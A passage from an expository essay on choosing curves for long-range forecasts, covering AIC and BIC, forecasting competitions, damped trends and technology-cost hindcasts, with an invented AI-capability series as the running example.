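A criterion that picks the best model far more often may still forecast only slightly better. In a larger test with 150 explanatory variables, the new criterion picked the best candidate 96% of the time, conditional AIC 88% and marginal AIC 2%. Their average prediction errors were 2.43, 2.44 and 2.45 respectively, so marginal AIC's error was less than 1% higher than the new criterion's.

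Rabinowicz and Rosset also used skull measurements of 27 children at ages 8, 10 and 12 to predict the measurements at 14. Their estimate of the prediction error came closest to the actual error, and the two standard estimates were too low. When the age to predict was 10 or 12, between the fitted ages, their estimate and conditional AIC performed about equally well.

These results assume that the candidates' average predictions are correct at both the old and the new points. Rabinowicz and Rosset also derive a correction for biased candidates, but it contains the true mean values at the new points, which the forecaster is trying to find. They describe this version as less useful for that reason.

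### If the curvature is real

The comparison between the line and the quadratic has so far counted only the cost of estimating an extra coefficient. Suppose the true series also contains the curved term β(√5/2)(3x² − 1), where β is its root-mean-square size over the data. A straight-line forecast leaves this term out. The expected squared errors around the true curve are

line: (σ²/n)(1 + 3x²) + β² × (5/4)(3x² − 1)²

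quadratic: (σ²/n)(1 + 3x²) + (σ²/n) × (5/4)(3x² − 1)²

The factor (5/4)(3x² − 1)² multiplies both the line's squared bias and the quadratic's extra variance. It cancels from the comparison, and the quadratic has the smaller expected error whenever

nβ²/σ² > 1

at any distance, apart from the two points inside the data where the factor is zero. Casella and Consonni's condition for prediction within the data was the same. Distance raises the cost of a wrong choice in either direction, but it does not by itself favor the simpler curve.

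FAIC favors the line at long distances because it measures variance at the target date but bias only at the observed dates. If nβ²/σ² is 2, leaving out the curvature worsens the line's fit term by about 2. At x = 3, the line's squared bias on the same scale is 2 × 845 = 1,690, while the quadratic's extra variance is 845. The quadratic is therefore the better forecast, but FAIC selects the line. FAIC assumes that every candidate model contains the truth, so it leaves out the line's bias at the target, which is the line's main source of error.

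Ordinary AIC does surprisingly well in this comparison. Noise inflates the estimate of nβ²/σ² by 1 on average, so AIC's threshold of 2 corresponds to a true value of about 1, which is the break-even point at every forecast distance. BIC's threshold with 17 data points is 2.8, so it leaves out some curvature that would improve the forecast on average. In the invented series the estimate is about 2.1, so the true value may well be close to 1. If it is, the exponential and the superexponential have about the same expected error at year ten, even though their forecasts are far apart.

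A term that falls just short of a threshold can still matter a lot far from the data. At AIC's threshold with 17 points, β is σ√(2/17), or 0.34σ. If the true curvature is that large and the forecaster omits it, the line misses by 0.8 noise units at the last data point, which is less than the ordinary scatter, but by 10 at x = 3. At BIC's threshold, the error at x = 3 is 12 noise units. For the invented series, the exact formula for 17 dates gives an error at year eight of a factor of about 16 at AIC's threshold and about 27 at BIC's.

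A forecast between the line and the quadratic can do better than either. Suppose the forecaster multiplies the estimated curvature by a fraction between 0 and 1. With r = nβ²/σ², the fraction that minimizes the expected squared error is r/(1 + r), again at any distance. When r = 1, the best forecast on the log scale is halfway between the two, and it halves the part of the expected squared error due to curvature. Nobody knows r in practice, but this gives some reason to expect averaging to work well when the data barely distinguish the candidates.

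Ridge regression and the lasso, two common methods that shrink coefficients towards zero, must have substantial bias for some targets, as Tripuraneni and Mackey (2019) prove in *Single Point Transductive Prediction*. The paper also describes methods that reduce this bias by using the target's position when making the prediction.

The break-even rule also assumes that the truth is no more complicated than a quadratic. A small cubic component, with a root-mean-square size of σ/√17 (0.24σ) over the 17 points, would be exactly at the break-even point for its own coefficient, and BIC would usually drop it. But at x = 3 it would move the true value by 40σ, far more than the error from misjudging the squared term. Comparing the line with the quadratic statistically is therefore useful only if the forecaster has some other reason to exclude such components.

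### Reweighting past data

When the inputs to be predicted follow a different distribution from the fitted inputs, statisticians speak of covariate shift. A common remedy, importance weighting, gives each data point the weight

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

where the two densities describe how common that input is among the targets and in the data. If a laboratory has results from many small models and a few large ones, and wants to predict the performance of more large ones, this makes the large models count for more in the fit.

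The method needs the range of forecast dates to overlap the range of measured dates. If every target lies after the last measurement, p_new is zero at every past date, so all the weights are zero and there is no data left to fit. More data from the same four years would not help. Flexible machine-learning systems have the same difficulty. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes them as performing poorly outside the range of their training data, and the method it proposes extrapolates only under additional conditions on the problem.

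Forecasters sometimes use a milder form of weighting that gives recent points more influence. The target still lies outside the data, and the variance increases. Fitting the line only to the later half of a 17-point series raises its standard deviation at x = 3 from 1.3 to about 3.0 noise units, but reduces the error from curvature at AIC's threshold from 10 to about 7 noise units. The shorter fit is therefore better only if the curvature is real.

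### Simplicity depends on the scale

The penalties count parameters only after the forecaster has chosen the axes. For example, the table takes a score that rises from 10 to 20 over four years and extends three curves through those two values. Each curve is a straight line on some scale, so each has two parameters, an intercept and a slope.

| Year | Straight on an ordinary axis | Straight on a log axis | Straight in 1/score |
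|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 25 | 28.3 | 40 |
| 8 | 30 | 40 | Infinite |

Within the four years, no two of these curves differ by more than 12.5%. By year eight, the third curve, a hyperbola, has gone to infinity. AIC and BIC apply the same penalty to all three, so parsimony is no reason to prefer the exponential to the hyperbola.

A forecaster can still compare a curve fitted to the logarithm of the score y with one fitted to y itself by adding 2 Σ ln yᵢ to the AIC or BIC of the log fit. The result then depends partly on whether the noise is constant or proportional to the score, which may have little to do with the long-run shape. A forecaster could choose the log fit because its noise is more even and end up forecasting permanent exponential growth.

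How far a prediction lies outside the data also depends on the scale. Suppose a laboratory has trained models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations and wants to predict a run of 10²⁴. If x is scaled so that the data run from −1 to 1, the target is at x = 3 on a logarithmic axis, one data span past the end, and at about x = 2,000 on an ordinary axis. The logarithmic axis makes the extrapolation look modest, but it is modest only if the power law is correct.

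A similar problem arises with limits to growth. An S-shaped curve with an unknown ceiling needs one more parameter than an exponential. While the data remain far below the ceiling, that parameter hardly improves the fit, so any of the penalties will usually favor the exponential. That choice assumes there is no ceiling, even though the data provide little evidence either way.

### Simplicity and prediction under new conditions

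In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's work to defend the preference for simple theories in science. Akaike's theorem relates extra parameters to lost accuracy on new data, so they argued that simplicity matters because it helps scientists predict, whether or not the world is simple.

Forster and Sober's argument depends on AIC's requirement that new data come from the same source as the old. Moll, Steel and Montgomery's *AIC and the challenge of complexity*, whose case study comes from ecology, argues that future observations are unlikely to meet this requirement. Forster and Sober give a reason to avoid overfitting the past four years of data, but their argument doesn't show that the straighter curve will predict year ten better.

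Researchers who can create new conditions can use a different test. *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2000) proposes estimating each model's parameters under one set of experimental conditions, then scoring its predictions under another without refitting. In ordinary cross-validation the conditions stay the same, so in a very large sample the fitted and test data become almost identical, and the model that fits one best will also do best on the other.

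One of their examples concerns the probability that consumers buy a product, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the product becomes more useful to them. They fitted three models to the middle fifth of the range and tested them on the rest. A fifth-degree polynomial fitted best. A logistic curve, which is a straight line when the vertical axis shows log-odds, predicted the rest best, with an average loss of 3.6 relative to the true model. The polynomial's loss was 9.6 and an ordinary straight line's was 95.7. The logistic curve and the straight line have two parameters each, so the large gap between them came from the scale and not from the number of parameters. (The paper prints the same 3.6 and 9.6 for a different division of the data and a cubic polynomial, so one pair is probably a misprint, but the logistic curve wins in both versions.)

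In their second example, the losing models rank in the opposite order. The task was to predict which of two gambles people would choose. The choices were simulated with a psychological model that they had fitted to real experiments. They fitted the candidate models to 17 gambles with small or medium payoffs and tested them on 12 with large payoffs. Scores are relative to the model that generated the data, and lower is better.

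| Candidate | Parameters | AIC on smaller payoffs | Misfit on large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Based on the right mechanism | 2 | 177 | 272 |
| Flexible | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |

AIC preferred the six-parameter model, which then did more than ten times worse than the one-parameter model. The one-parameter model took account of how variable the payoffs were, as the true model did, but it got some details wrong, such as treating the value of money as proportional to its amount. However, Busemeyer and Wang built the candidates knowing the true mechanism, which a forecaster usually doesn't know.

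The method also requires parameters that stay the same under the new conditions and enough data to estimate them precisely. A laboratory can try to meet these requirements for a trend against resources, but for a trend against time the only substitute is validation in time order. To test a forecast one data span ahead on the invented series, the forecaster could fit the curves to the first two years and predict year four. That leaves nine points for the fit. A quadratic's prediction at that distance would then have a standard deviation of about 8 noise units, so its success or failure in this single test would be weak evidence about year ten.

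## Forecasting competitions: simple against complex methods

A short series allows few validation tests of long-range forecasts. Forecasting competitions gather more evidence by using many series. The organizers hold back the last few values of every series, entrants forecast them from the earlier values, and the organizers average the errors. The best known are the M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982.

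### From M1 to M5

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 time series and found that simple exponential smoothing forecast better than ARIMA models. Simple exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of past values, with less weight on older ones, and uses it as the forecast for every future date. ARIMA models predict each value from recent values and recent errors, and an analyst had to choose the form of the model for each series. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, describes the hostile reaction at the Royal Statistical Society, where one critic suggested that the pair were just more comfortable with simple methods. Makridakis and Hibon responded with a competition that anyone could enter.

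| Competition | First results | Series | Longest forecast distance | Methods that did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months | Simple exponential smoothing, after seasonal adjustment |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 | 15 months | No-change forecasts and averaged exponential smoothing |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months | Theta; ForecastPro software |
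| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months for most series | A hybrid with a neural network; weighted averages |
| M5 | 2020 | About 42,000 | 28 days | Averages of machine-learning models |

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, calculated that the percentage errors of a few simple methods were lower than those of the complex entries by 34% in the M1 competition, 27% in M2 and nearly 1% in M3. They think the difference shrank because entrants had learned from earlier rounds and submitted fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly.

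Makridakis and Hibon presented the M3 competition as further support for simple methods. Hyndman objects that its two best entries, Theta and ForecastPro, were not obviously simple. Theta's inventors described it in a highly complicated way, although it later turned out to average a straight-line trend with simple exponential smoothing. ForecastPro, a commercial program, chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA with the help of BIC.

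The top two entries in the M4 competition were complex methods that beat simpler ones, which the organizers had predicted would not happen, according to *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020). The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and its error was almost 10% below that of a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods. The runner-up, FFORMA, used machine learning to weight forecasts from several methods, most of them statistical. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of methods. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the plain average.

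Machine learning won outright in M5, which covered daily sales at Walmart. The top entries combined several models and used gradient boosting, according to *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022). Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. M6, which began in 2022, covered the prices of 50 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, so it has little bearing on growth trends.

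*Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) measured progress by running leading methods from M1, M3 and M4 on the data from all three competitions. One measure divides the average error by the typical change between periods (or between the same season in successive years) in the data used for fitting. On the M4 data, this scaled error was 1.41 for M1's simple exponential smoothing, 1.30 for Theta and 1.17 for FFORMA. The gaps are smaller on a percentage measure, where the errors were 12.8%, 12.4% and 11.8%.

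### Complexity learned from other series

AIC and BIC penalize parameters that a forecaster estimates from the series being forecast. A neural network trained on thousands of series may have far more parameters than any one series has data points, but it estimates them from all the series together. The success of machine learning in M4 and M5 is therefore weak evidence against penalizing parameters when the forecaster has only one short series.

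Makridakis and colleagues report that machine learning did poorly on individual series and on large, mixed collections. In an earlier test on 1,045 monthly M3 series, the best machine-learning method was less accurate than the worst statistical one. They suggest that one possible reason is the large number of parameters in machine-learning methods. Machine learning has done well on big collections of similar series, such as Amazon's product sales.

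More recent systems learn from other series in advance. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, describes pretrained models that often outperform traditional methods without any training on the series they forecast. A flexible curve fitted from scratch to 17 points doesn't use information from other series.

### Green and Armstrong's review

Green and Armstrong provide the largest tally in favor of simplicity, with 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The simple method was more accurate or about equally accurate in 81. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. In the 62 comparisons that involved extrapolation methods, the simple method did at least as well in 51.

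However, the review defines a simple method as one that the users of the forecast can understand, and it explicitly excludes the number of variables from that definition. One of its simple methods predicts US presidential elections from 27 equally weighted variables. That method's errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical regression model in the comparison. The 27 variables do little harm because the method doesn't estimate a separate weight for each.

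Green and Armstrong counted averaging several forecasts as a simple method, but Henry Brighton and Gerd Gigerenzer, writing in the same journal issue, did not. Green and Armstrong also asked other researchers for contrary evidence, but left out most of the studies they received because those studies measured complexity by the number of variables. Two researchers whose study they included disputed how Green and Armstrong's review interpreted their neural network results.

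Green and Armstrong call their estimates crude and don't claim to have found every relevant study. Their review also predates M4. Even if the 27% figure is right, it compares methods that users find easy to follow with methods they find hard to follow, so it doesn't measure the gain from choosing curves by BIC.

### AIC, BIC and validation on the same data

*Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting* (Billah, King and colleagues, 2005) compares three ways of choosing an exponential smoothing method: picking the one that best predicts withheld data, always using the most general one, or applying an information criterion. Using an information criterion appeared to work best on simulated series and M3 data, but only if the criterion was AIC. *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion* (Snyder and Ord, 2009) also reports that AIC did better than validation on withheld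 data, but only slightly.

*Combining and Pooling Forecasts Based on Selection Criteria*, by Barrow, Kourentzes and Petropoulos, gives figures for the M3 series that show the size of the differences more clearly. The table shows average percentage errors. The first three rows are for methods that select one model for each series, and the last two are for methods that average all the candidates.

| Rule | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
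|---|---|---|---|
| Select by AIC | 18.86 | 9.89 | 14.38 |
| Select by BIC | 17.86 | 9.77 | 14.29 |
| Select by validation | 17.85 | 9.95 | 14.79 |
| Average with equal weights | 16.65 | 9.64 | 15.20 |
| Average with Akaike weights | 17.59 | 9.59 | 14.06 |

BIC had a lower average error than AIC, by about 5% on yearly series and about 1% on quarterly and monthly series. The two criteria chose the same exponential smoothing model for 86.5% of the yearly series, so the yearly gap comes from the other 13.5%. BIC's advantage on yearly series was smaller in median error (9.36 against 9.68), which suggests that part of its advantage in average error came from avoiding a few large misses. AIC had the lower median error on quarterly and monthly series.

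These results show no clear winner between AIC and BIC, though they slightly favor the stronger penalty for short yearly series, which are the closest to a trend in AI capability. How the criteria measure fit may matter more than the size of the penalty. In *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018) note that these criteria usually judge a model by its one-step-ahead fit. Using that fit to choose a model for longer forecasts assumes that the model is true. They cite evidence from *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015) that selecting on one-step-ahead forecasts has disadvantages and that validation at a suitable forecast horizon selects models well.

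The ARIMA models that did so badly in the early competitions improved once software chose their form by AIC. In reruns by Makridakis and colleagues, ARIMA then had a lower scaled error than automatically selected exponential smoothing on M4 data (1.24 against 1.27) but a higher one on M3 data (1.18 against 1.16), although they say that ARIMA surpassed exponential smoothing in both. A penalty can thus keep a flexible family of models from overfitting without making it clearly better than a simpler one.

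### Averaging with Akaike weights

A forecaster can also use the criteria to weight the candidates. Let Δᵢ be the gap between model i's AIC and the lowest AIC on the list. The model's Akaike weight is

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. A model 2 points behind the best gets 37% of the best model's weight, and one 10 points behind gets less than 1%. The same formula works with AICc or BIC.

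In the invented capability series, AIC favors the superexponential by 0.4, so it gets 55% of the weight and the exponential gets 45%. BIC reverses the two shares. Averaging the year-ten forecasts on the log scale gives about 183 million with AIC weights and 109 million with BIC weights. Switching from AIC to BIC therefore divides the averaged forecast by only 1.7, compared with 181 when the forecaster selects a single curve. Averaging the raw values instead would give about a billion with either set of weights, because the larger forecast dominates the average.

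Kolassa (2011), in *Combining exponential smoothing forecasts using Akaike weights*, tested weights based on AIC, AICc and BIC on the M1 and M3 data. The weighted averages forecast better than single models selected by the same criteria. Neither weighted nor equal averages were consistently better than the other, and equal averages sometimes did worse than a single selected model. The table above shows the same pattern, with equal weights best on yearly data but worse than every selection rule on monthly data, and Akaike weights better than all three selection rules at every frequency.

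The case for estimating the weights in a combined forecast predates Akaike weights. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tried five ways of estimating them, and two beat both the individual methods and a simple average. Many later studies found equal weights hard to beat. A common explanation is that errors in estimating the weights cancel the benefit of weighting the methods unequally.

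Averaging helps partly because it doesn't rely on a single model that may have fit the data well by chance, which is the problem behind Hansen's winner's curse. It can also give more realistic uncertainty ranges. Makridakis and colleagues found that 95% intervals from automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA routines contained as few as 76.8% of the M1 and M3 outcomes. They think the main cause is that the intervals are calculated as if the selected model were correct. FFORMA, which combines the intervals of several methods, covered 94.5% of outcomes on average.

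Fildes and Petropoulos found that model selection can still outperform averaging when one method is clearly dominant or conditions are stable. A forecaster who knew in advance which model would do best for each series could reduce errors by up to 30% compared with using the best single model for all of them. The selection rules capture only a small part of that gain.

### The damped trend

In 1985 Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie proposed a form of exponential smoothing in which the trend fades as the forecast goes further out. The method keeps a running estimate of the level, ℓ, and of the slope, b:

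ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)φbₜ₋₁

ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ

The smoothing parameters α and β set how quickly the level and the slope respond to new data. The damping parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. When φ = 1, the forecast is a straight line. When φ is smaller, each step adds less than the one before, and the forecast levels off at ℓₜ + bₜφ/(1 − φ).

Damping therefore adds a parameter and makes the forecast more cautious. The next table shows damping applied to the logarithm of the invented capability score. The forecast starts from the exponential fit's last value of 2,560 and its slope of half a doubling per quarter.

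| Forecast distance | No damping | φ = 0.98 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 3,620 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| 1 year | 10,200 | 9,570 | 7,480 |
| 6 years | 10.5 million | 1.75 million | 45,200 |

AIC's penalty depends only on the number of parameters, so it is the same for the superexponential's squared term as for damping. By year ten, however, the squared term multiplies the exponential's forecast by 181, while damping with φ = 0.9 divides it by about 230.

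Simplicity penalties often remove damping. Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis (2021), in *Model combinations through revised base-rates*, applied BIC to 20,616 yearly series from M1, M3 and M4. BIC chose a damped trend for 3.6% of them, although one of the two damped models forecast best for more than a quarter. It most often chose a model with an undamped straight-line trend, selecting it for 44.6% of the series, but that model forecast best for only 24.1%. The paper reports similar findings for AIC and AICc.

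Damped methods won in a quarter of cases, which doesn't show that damping is superior, because two of the six candidates were damped and chance alone might have given them a third of the wins. Average accuracy is better evidence. According to *Automatic method selection in exponential smoothing*, selection procedures often choose something simpler than the damped trend, but they have not forecast better on average than applying the damped trend to every series. In this case, preferring simpler methods did not improve accuracy and often made the forecasts more extreme.

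Petropoulos and his co-authors use BIC's track record to correct its choices. Over many reference series, they record which model BIC chose and which model then forecast best. For a new series, they use the model that most often forecast best when BIC made the same choice. They can also use those frequencies as weights to average the models' forecasts. Both versions did better than standard statistical benchmarks.

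Theta, the M3 winner, is similarly cautious. It averages a rising line with a flat forecast, so it projects only about half of the fitted slope. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) treats caution as a principle and reports that 102 of 105 papers with experimental comparisons support its guidelines. It defines a conservative forecast as one that agrees with everything known about the past and present. By that definition, damping a trend could be less conservative than extending it if there are good reasons for the trend to continue.

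### Economic series and short distances

About 80% of the M3 series and 88% of the M4 series describe companies, industries, national economies or financial markets. Flat forecasts often do well on such data, but for a score that doubles every six months, a flat forecast is too low by a factor of four after one year. Damping did well on series whose growth often faded, so its good record may not carry over to AI. Forecasting methods should be tested separately on technology series, which are closer to AI trends.

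Forecast distances in these competitions are short compared with the histories. Yearly series in M4 had at least 13 fitted values, and entrants forecast at most six years ahead, no more than half the span of the data. But year ten of the invented series lies one and a half spans past the data. Competition scores also average over all the steps up to the longest distance, so the nearer years strongly influence the ranking. One of M1's findings was that the accuracy of the methods depends on the forecast distance.

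Entrants in most of the competitions also knew less than a forecaster of AI would. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Makridakis, 1983) explains that entrants in M1 had no data on causes. The organizers usually concealed what each series measured, and Makridakis and colleagues suspect that this favored averaging over choosing a model to suit the series. A forecaster of AI trends can look at planned spending or chip supply before deciding whether growth is likely to fade.

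The candidate models differ as well. The standard software that Petropoulos and colleagues used excludes multiplicative trends, which grow exponentially, because they can produce explosive forecasts. That leaves only flat, straight and damped forecasts for yearly data. BIC was therefore never used to choose between exponential and superexponential growth on those 20,616 series.

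## Hindcasts across many technologies

Technology costs often fall exponentially for decades. Several research groups have used hindcasts to test trend laws on dozens of technologies at once. A hindcast is a forecast made only from data up to some past date and scored against what happened next.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction concerned the number of transistors on a chip. In the general version of Moore's law, a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. With c for unit cost, t for the date and x for cumulative production,

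Moore: ln c = a − bt

Wright: ln c = a − w ln x

Moore's law is a trend against time and Wright's law is a trend against a resource, but both are log-linear fits with one slope, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each law by least squares, made hindcasts from every possible date, and recorded the error in the logarithm of cost.

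| Law | Predicts cost from | Hindcast result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Date | Slightly worse than Wright at long distances |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short distances |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worst at long distances |
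| Nordhaus | Date and cumulative production | Dropped from the comparison |

The two laws with an extra slope did badly. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but made large, erratic forecast errors, so the researchers left it out of the final ranking. An analyst who went by fit alone could easily have chosen it. The researchers blame overfitting for the poor long-range forecasts of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen law. These results support using few parameters, but the paper doesn't report which law AIC or BIC would have chosen, so it doesn't show that a penalty would have picked the right one.

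The five remaining laws differed little in accuracy. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. For all five laws, the square root of the absolute log error grew by roughly 0.025 per year of forecast distance. In an example using data on home solar electricity up to 2009, the expected error was a factor of two for 2020 and about a factor of five for 2030.

Moore's and Wright's laws gave similar forecasts because cumulative production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production x grows at a steady rate r, ln x is linear in time, and the two laws coincide, with Moore's rate of cost decline b equal to Wright's exponent w times r. Past data then can't separate them, and their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of production changes.

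### Cost as a random walk

An ordinary regression treats each year's deviation from the trend as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that a shock to cost is permanent. In their model, a random walk with drift, the logarithm of cost y follows

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast starts from the latest observation and extends the average change over the past m years. That average depends only on the first and last points of the window.

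For a forecast τ years ahead, the error has variance

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimate of μ, which has variance K²/m and is multiplied by τ in the forecast. With m = 10, the bracket is 10 + 10 = 20 for a forecast 10 years ahead and 20 + 40 = 60 for one 20 years ahead, so doubling the distance triples the variance. If the forecaster also estimates K from the same window, the average squared error, measured against the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 9/7 here.

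An ordinary regression line gives a much narrower band. Ten yearly changes mean 11 data points. If s is the scatter around the line and d is the distance in years from the middle of the data, the usual prediction variance is

s²(1 + 1/11 + d²/110)

with d = 15 for the nearer forecast and d = 25 for the farther one. If the series is really a random walk, s is typically about 0.93K, because the line follows much of the wandering. The table compares the resulting standard deviations.

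| | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk forecast | 4.5K | 7.7K |
| Regression line, as the analyst would report it | 1.6K | 2.4K |
| Regression line, true error | 4.8K | 8.2K |

The regression forecast is only slightly less accurate than the random-walk forecast, but its reported uncertainty is about a third of the true uncertainty. For solar modules, with K of about 0.15, the analyst would report one standard deviation at 20 years as a factor of 1.4, when the true figure is 3.4. The narrow band would be correct if the shocks were temporary.

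Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the latest five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with distance about as predicted, but were roughly twice as large as the formula implies. The researchers could explain the excess by allowing neighbouring shocks to be correlated, with a parameter of 0.63. For m = 10, that raises the standard deviations in the first row of the table to 5.9K and 10.4K.

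They used one correlation parameter for every technology because the series were too short to estimate it separately for each. A shared value is probably wrong for many technologies, but they judged that noise in separate estimates would make the forecasts even worse. This is an argument for parsimony, though the evidence for it comes from thousands of forecast errors rather than from a penalty applied to one series.

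Longer windows also gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window reported in detail. If trends had changed direction often, forecasts based only on recent data should have been more accurate. Some of the series contain clear breaks, but on average, discarding the older data didn't improve the forecasts.

The two groups disagree about where a forecast should start. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average than a regression line, especially for short-range forecasts. Nagy and colleagues kept the regression line in 2013, partly because its errors were more stable.

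### Random walks that look curved

Permanent shocks also affect the choice between a straight line and a curve. The underlying trend of a random walk with constant drift is straight, but any single stretch of the walk tends to bend. With 17 points, the sum of squared errors around a straight line averages 19.0K², and adding a squared term removes an average of 7.0K², or 37%. If the noise is independent, an unnecessary squared term removes only about 7%.

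With 17 data points, AIC accepts the squared term if it removes at least 11% of the squared error, BIC if it removes at least 15%, and AICc if it removes at least 19%. On a random walk, all three will therefore often select curvature that isn't there. A stronger penalty helps a little, but the main problem is that the likelihood assumes independent noise.

In the invented capability series, the squared term removed about 13%, which would not be unusual for a random walk. If the scatter in that series came from permanent shocks, K would be about 0.42 doublings per quarter. Year ten is 24 quarters past the last data point, and the series has 16 quarterly changes, so the bracket is 24 + 36 = 60. The standard deviation is then 3.2 doublings, or a factor of about 9, compared with 1.7 under independent noise.

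### Experience curves and energy costs

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, applied the same approach to Wright's law. They modelled the yearly change in log cost as a constant times the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. They tested this model on 51 technologies, again with five yearly changes per forecast, and compared it with the random walk with drift.

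The hindcasts used the actual later values of cumulative production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Even with that advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. Its lead was clearest in the longest-range forecasts, which were few. The two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction. Both laws also fitted the past about equally well, so choosing between them by fit instead of hindcast error would have made little difference. An earlier study by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law much better.

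If production grows steadily, the error variance for Wright's law is the same as for Moore's. If production grows faster in the future than it did in the past, the forecast is effectively more distant. Suppose production grew steadily for ten years, and its logarithm then rises twice as fast for the next ten. The slope term quadruples from 10 to 40, so the bracket becomes 10 + 40 = 50 instead of 20. The same calculation applies to a trend against compute when companies speed up their spending, because each year then covers more distance along the compute axis than before.

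Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used methods of this kind in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers under different rates of deployment. They relied on tests against past data for more than 50 technologies and gave a range of probable costs for each scenario. Most earlier energy-economy models had underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost.

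Simple trend laws can also underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies in which expert judgement and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but at their longest forecast horizons progress was slightly slower than predicted. Neither result supports a general rule for correcting a log-linear forecast upwards or downwards.

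### Superexponential growth in information technology

The clearest evidence against straight lines on a log axis comes from much longer time series. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The series include only record-setting performances, so each follows the best available technology through several replacements, such as from punched cards to magnetic and optical disks.

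The researchers compared four functional forms, allowing for correlation between neighbouring deviations from the trend. Their main alternative to the exponential was

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks linearly and reaches zero at a definite date, when y becomes infinite. This hyperbola has five parameters, including two for the noise, compared with four for the exponential. The other candidates were a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially (five parameters), and two exponentials joined at a breakpoint (six).

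Statistical tests rejected the plain exponential for all six measures. AIC and BIC gave similar results. BIC preferred the broken exponential to the hyperbola for five of the six measures, even though the broken exponential has one more parameter. The differences were too small to rank the three alternatives confidently, and the three alternatives gave widely divergent extrapolations.

The researchers expected the broken exponential to forecast poorly even though it had the best BIC score, because a trend that has changed once may change again and the model can't predict when. They also warned that fits to past data are unreliable even with a penalty, and they thought the double exponential might predict best despite coming third on BIC. The study is good evidence that growth accelerated, but they reported no hindcasts for these curves, so it can't show which rule would have chosen the best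 forecast.

The 2013 hindcasts don't settle the matter either, because none of the six laws was a superexponential function of time and no series was longer than 39 years. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be only an approximation that holds for 50 years or less. If so, an exponential could forecast well for decades but still describe a full century incorrectly. AI capability series are far shorter, but AI capabilities also grow much faster, so it is unclear how many years of AI progress correspond to those decades.

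### Choosing between S-shaped curves

Technologies that spread through a population eventually run out of new users, so forecasters often fit S-shaped curves to their adoption. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, found 29 such models in the literature and sorted them into three classes by when growth stops accelerating. They tried to choose among the models using measures of fit and stability, then checked the forecasts on simulated data.

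The right class of model was easier to identify than the best model within it. Combined forecasts tended to beat those of their component models. Fit and stability didn't reliably identify a best model, so a different selection rule could easily have chosen another one.

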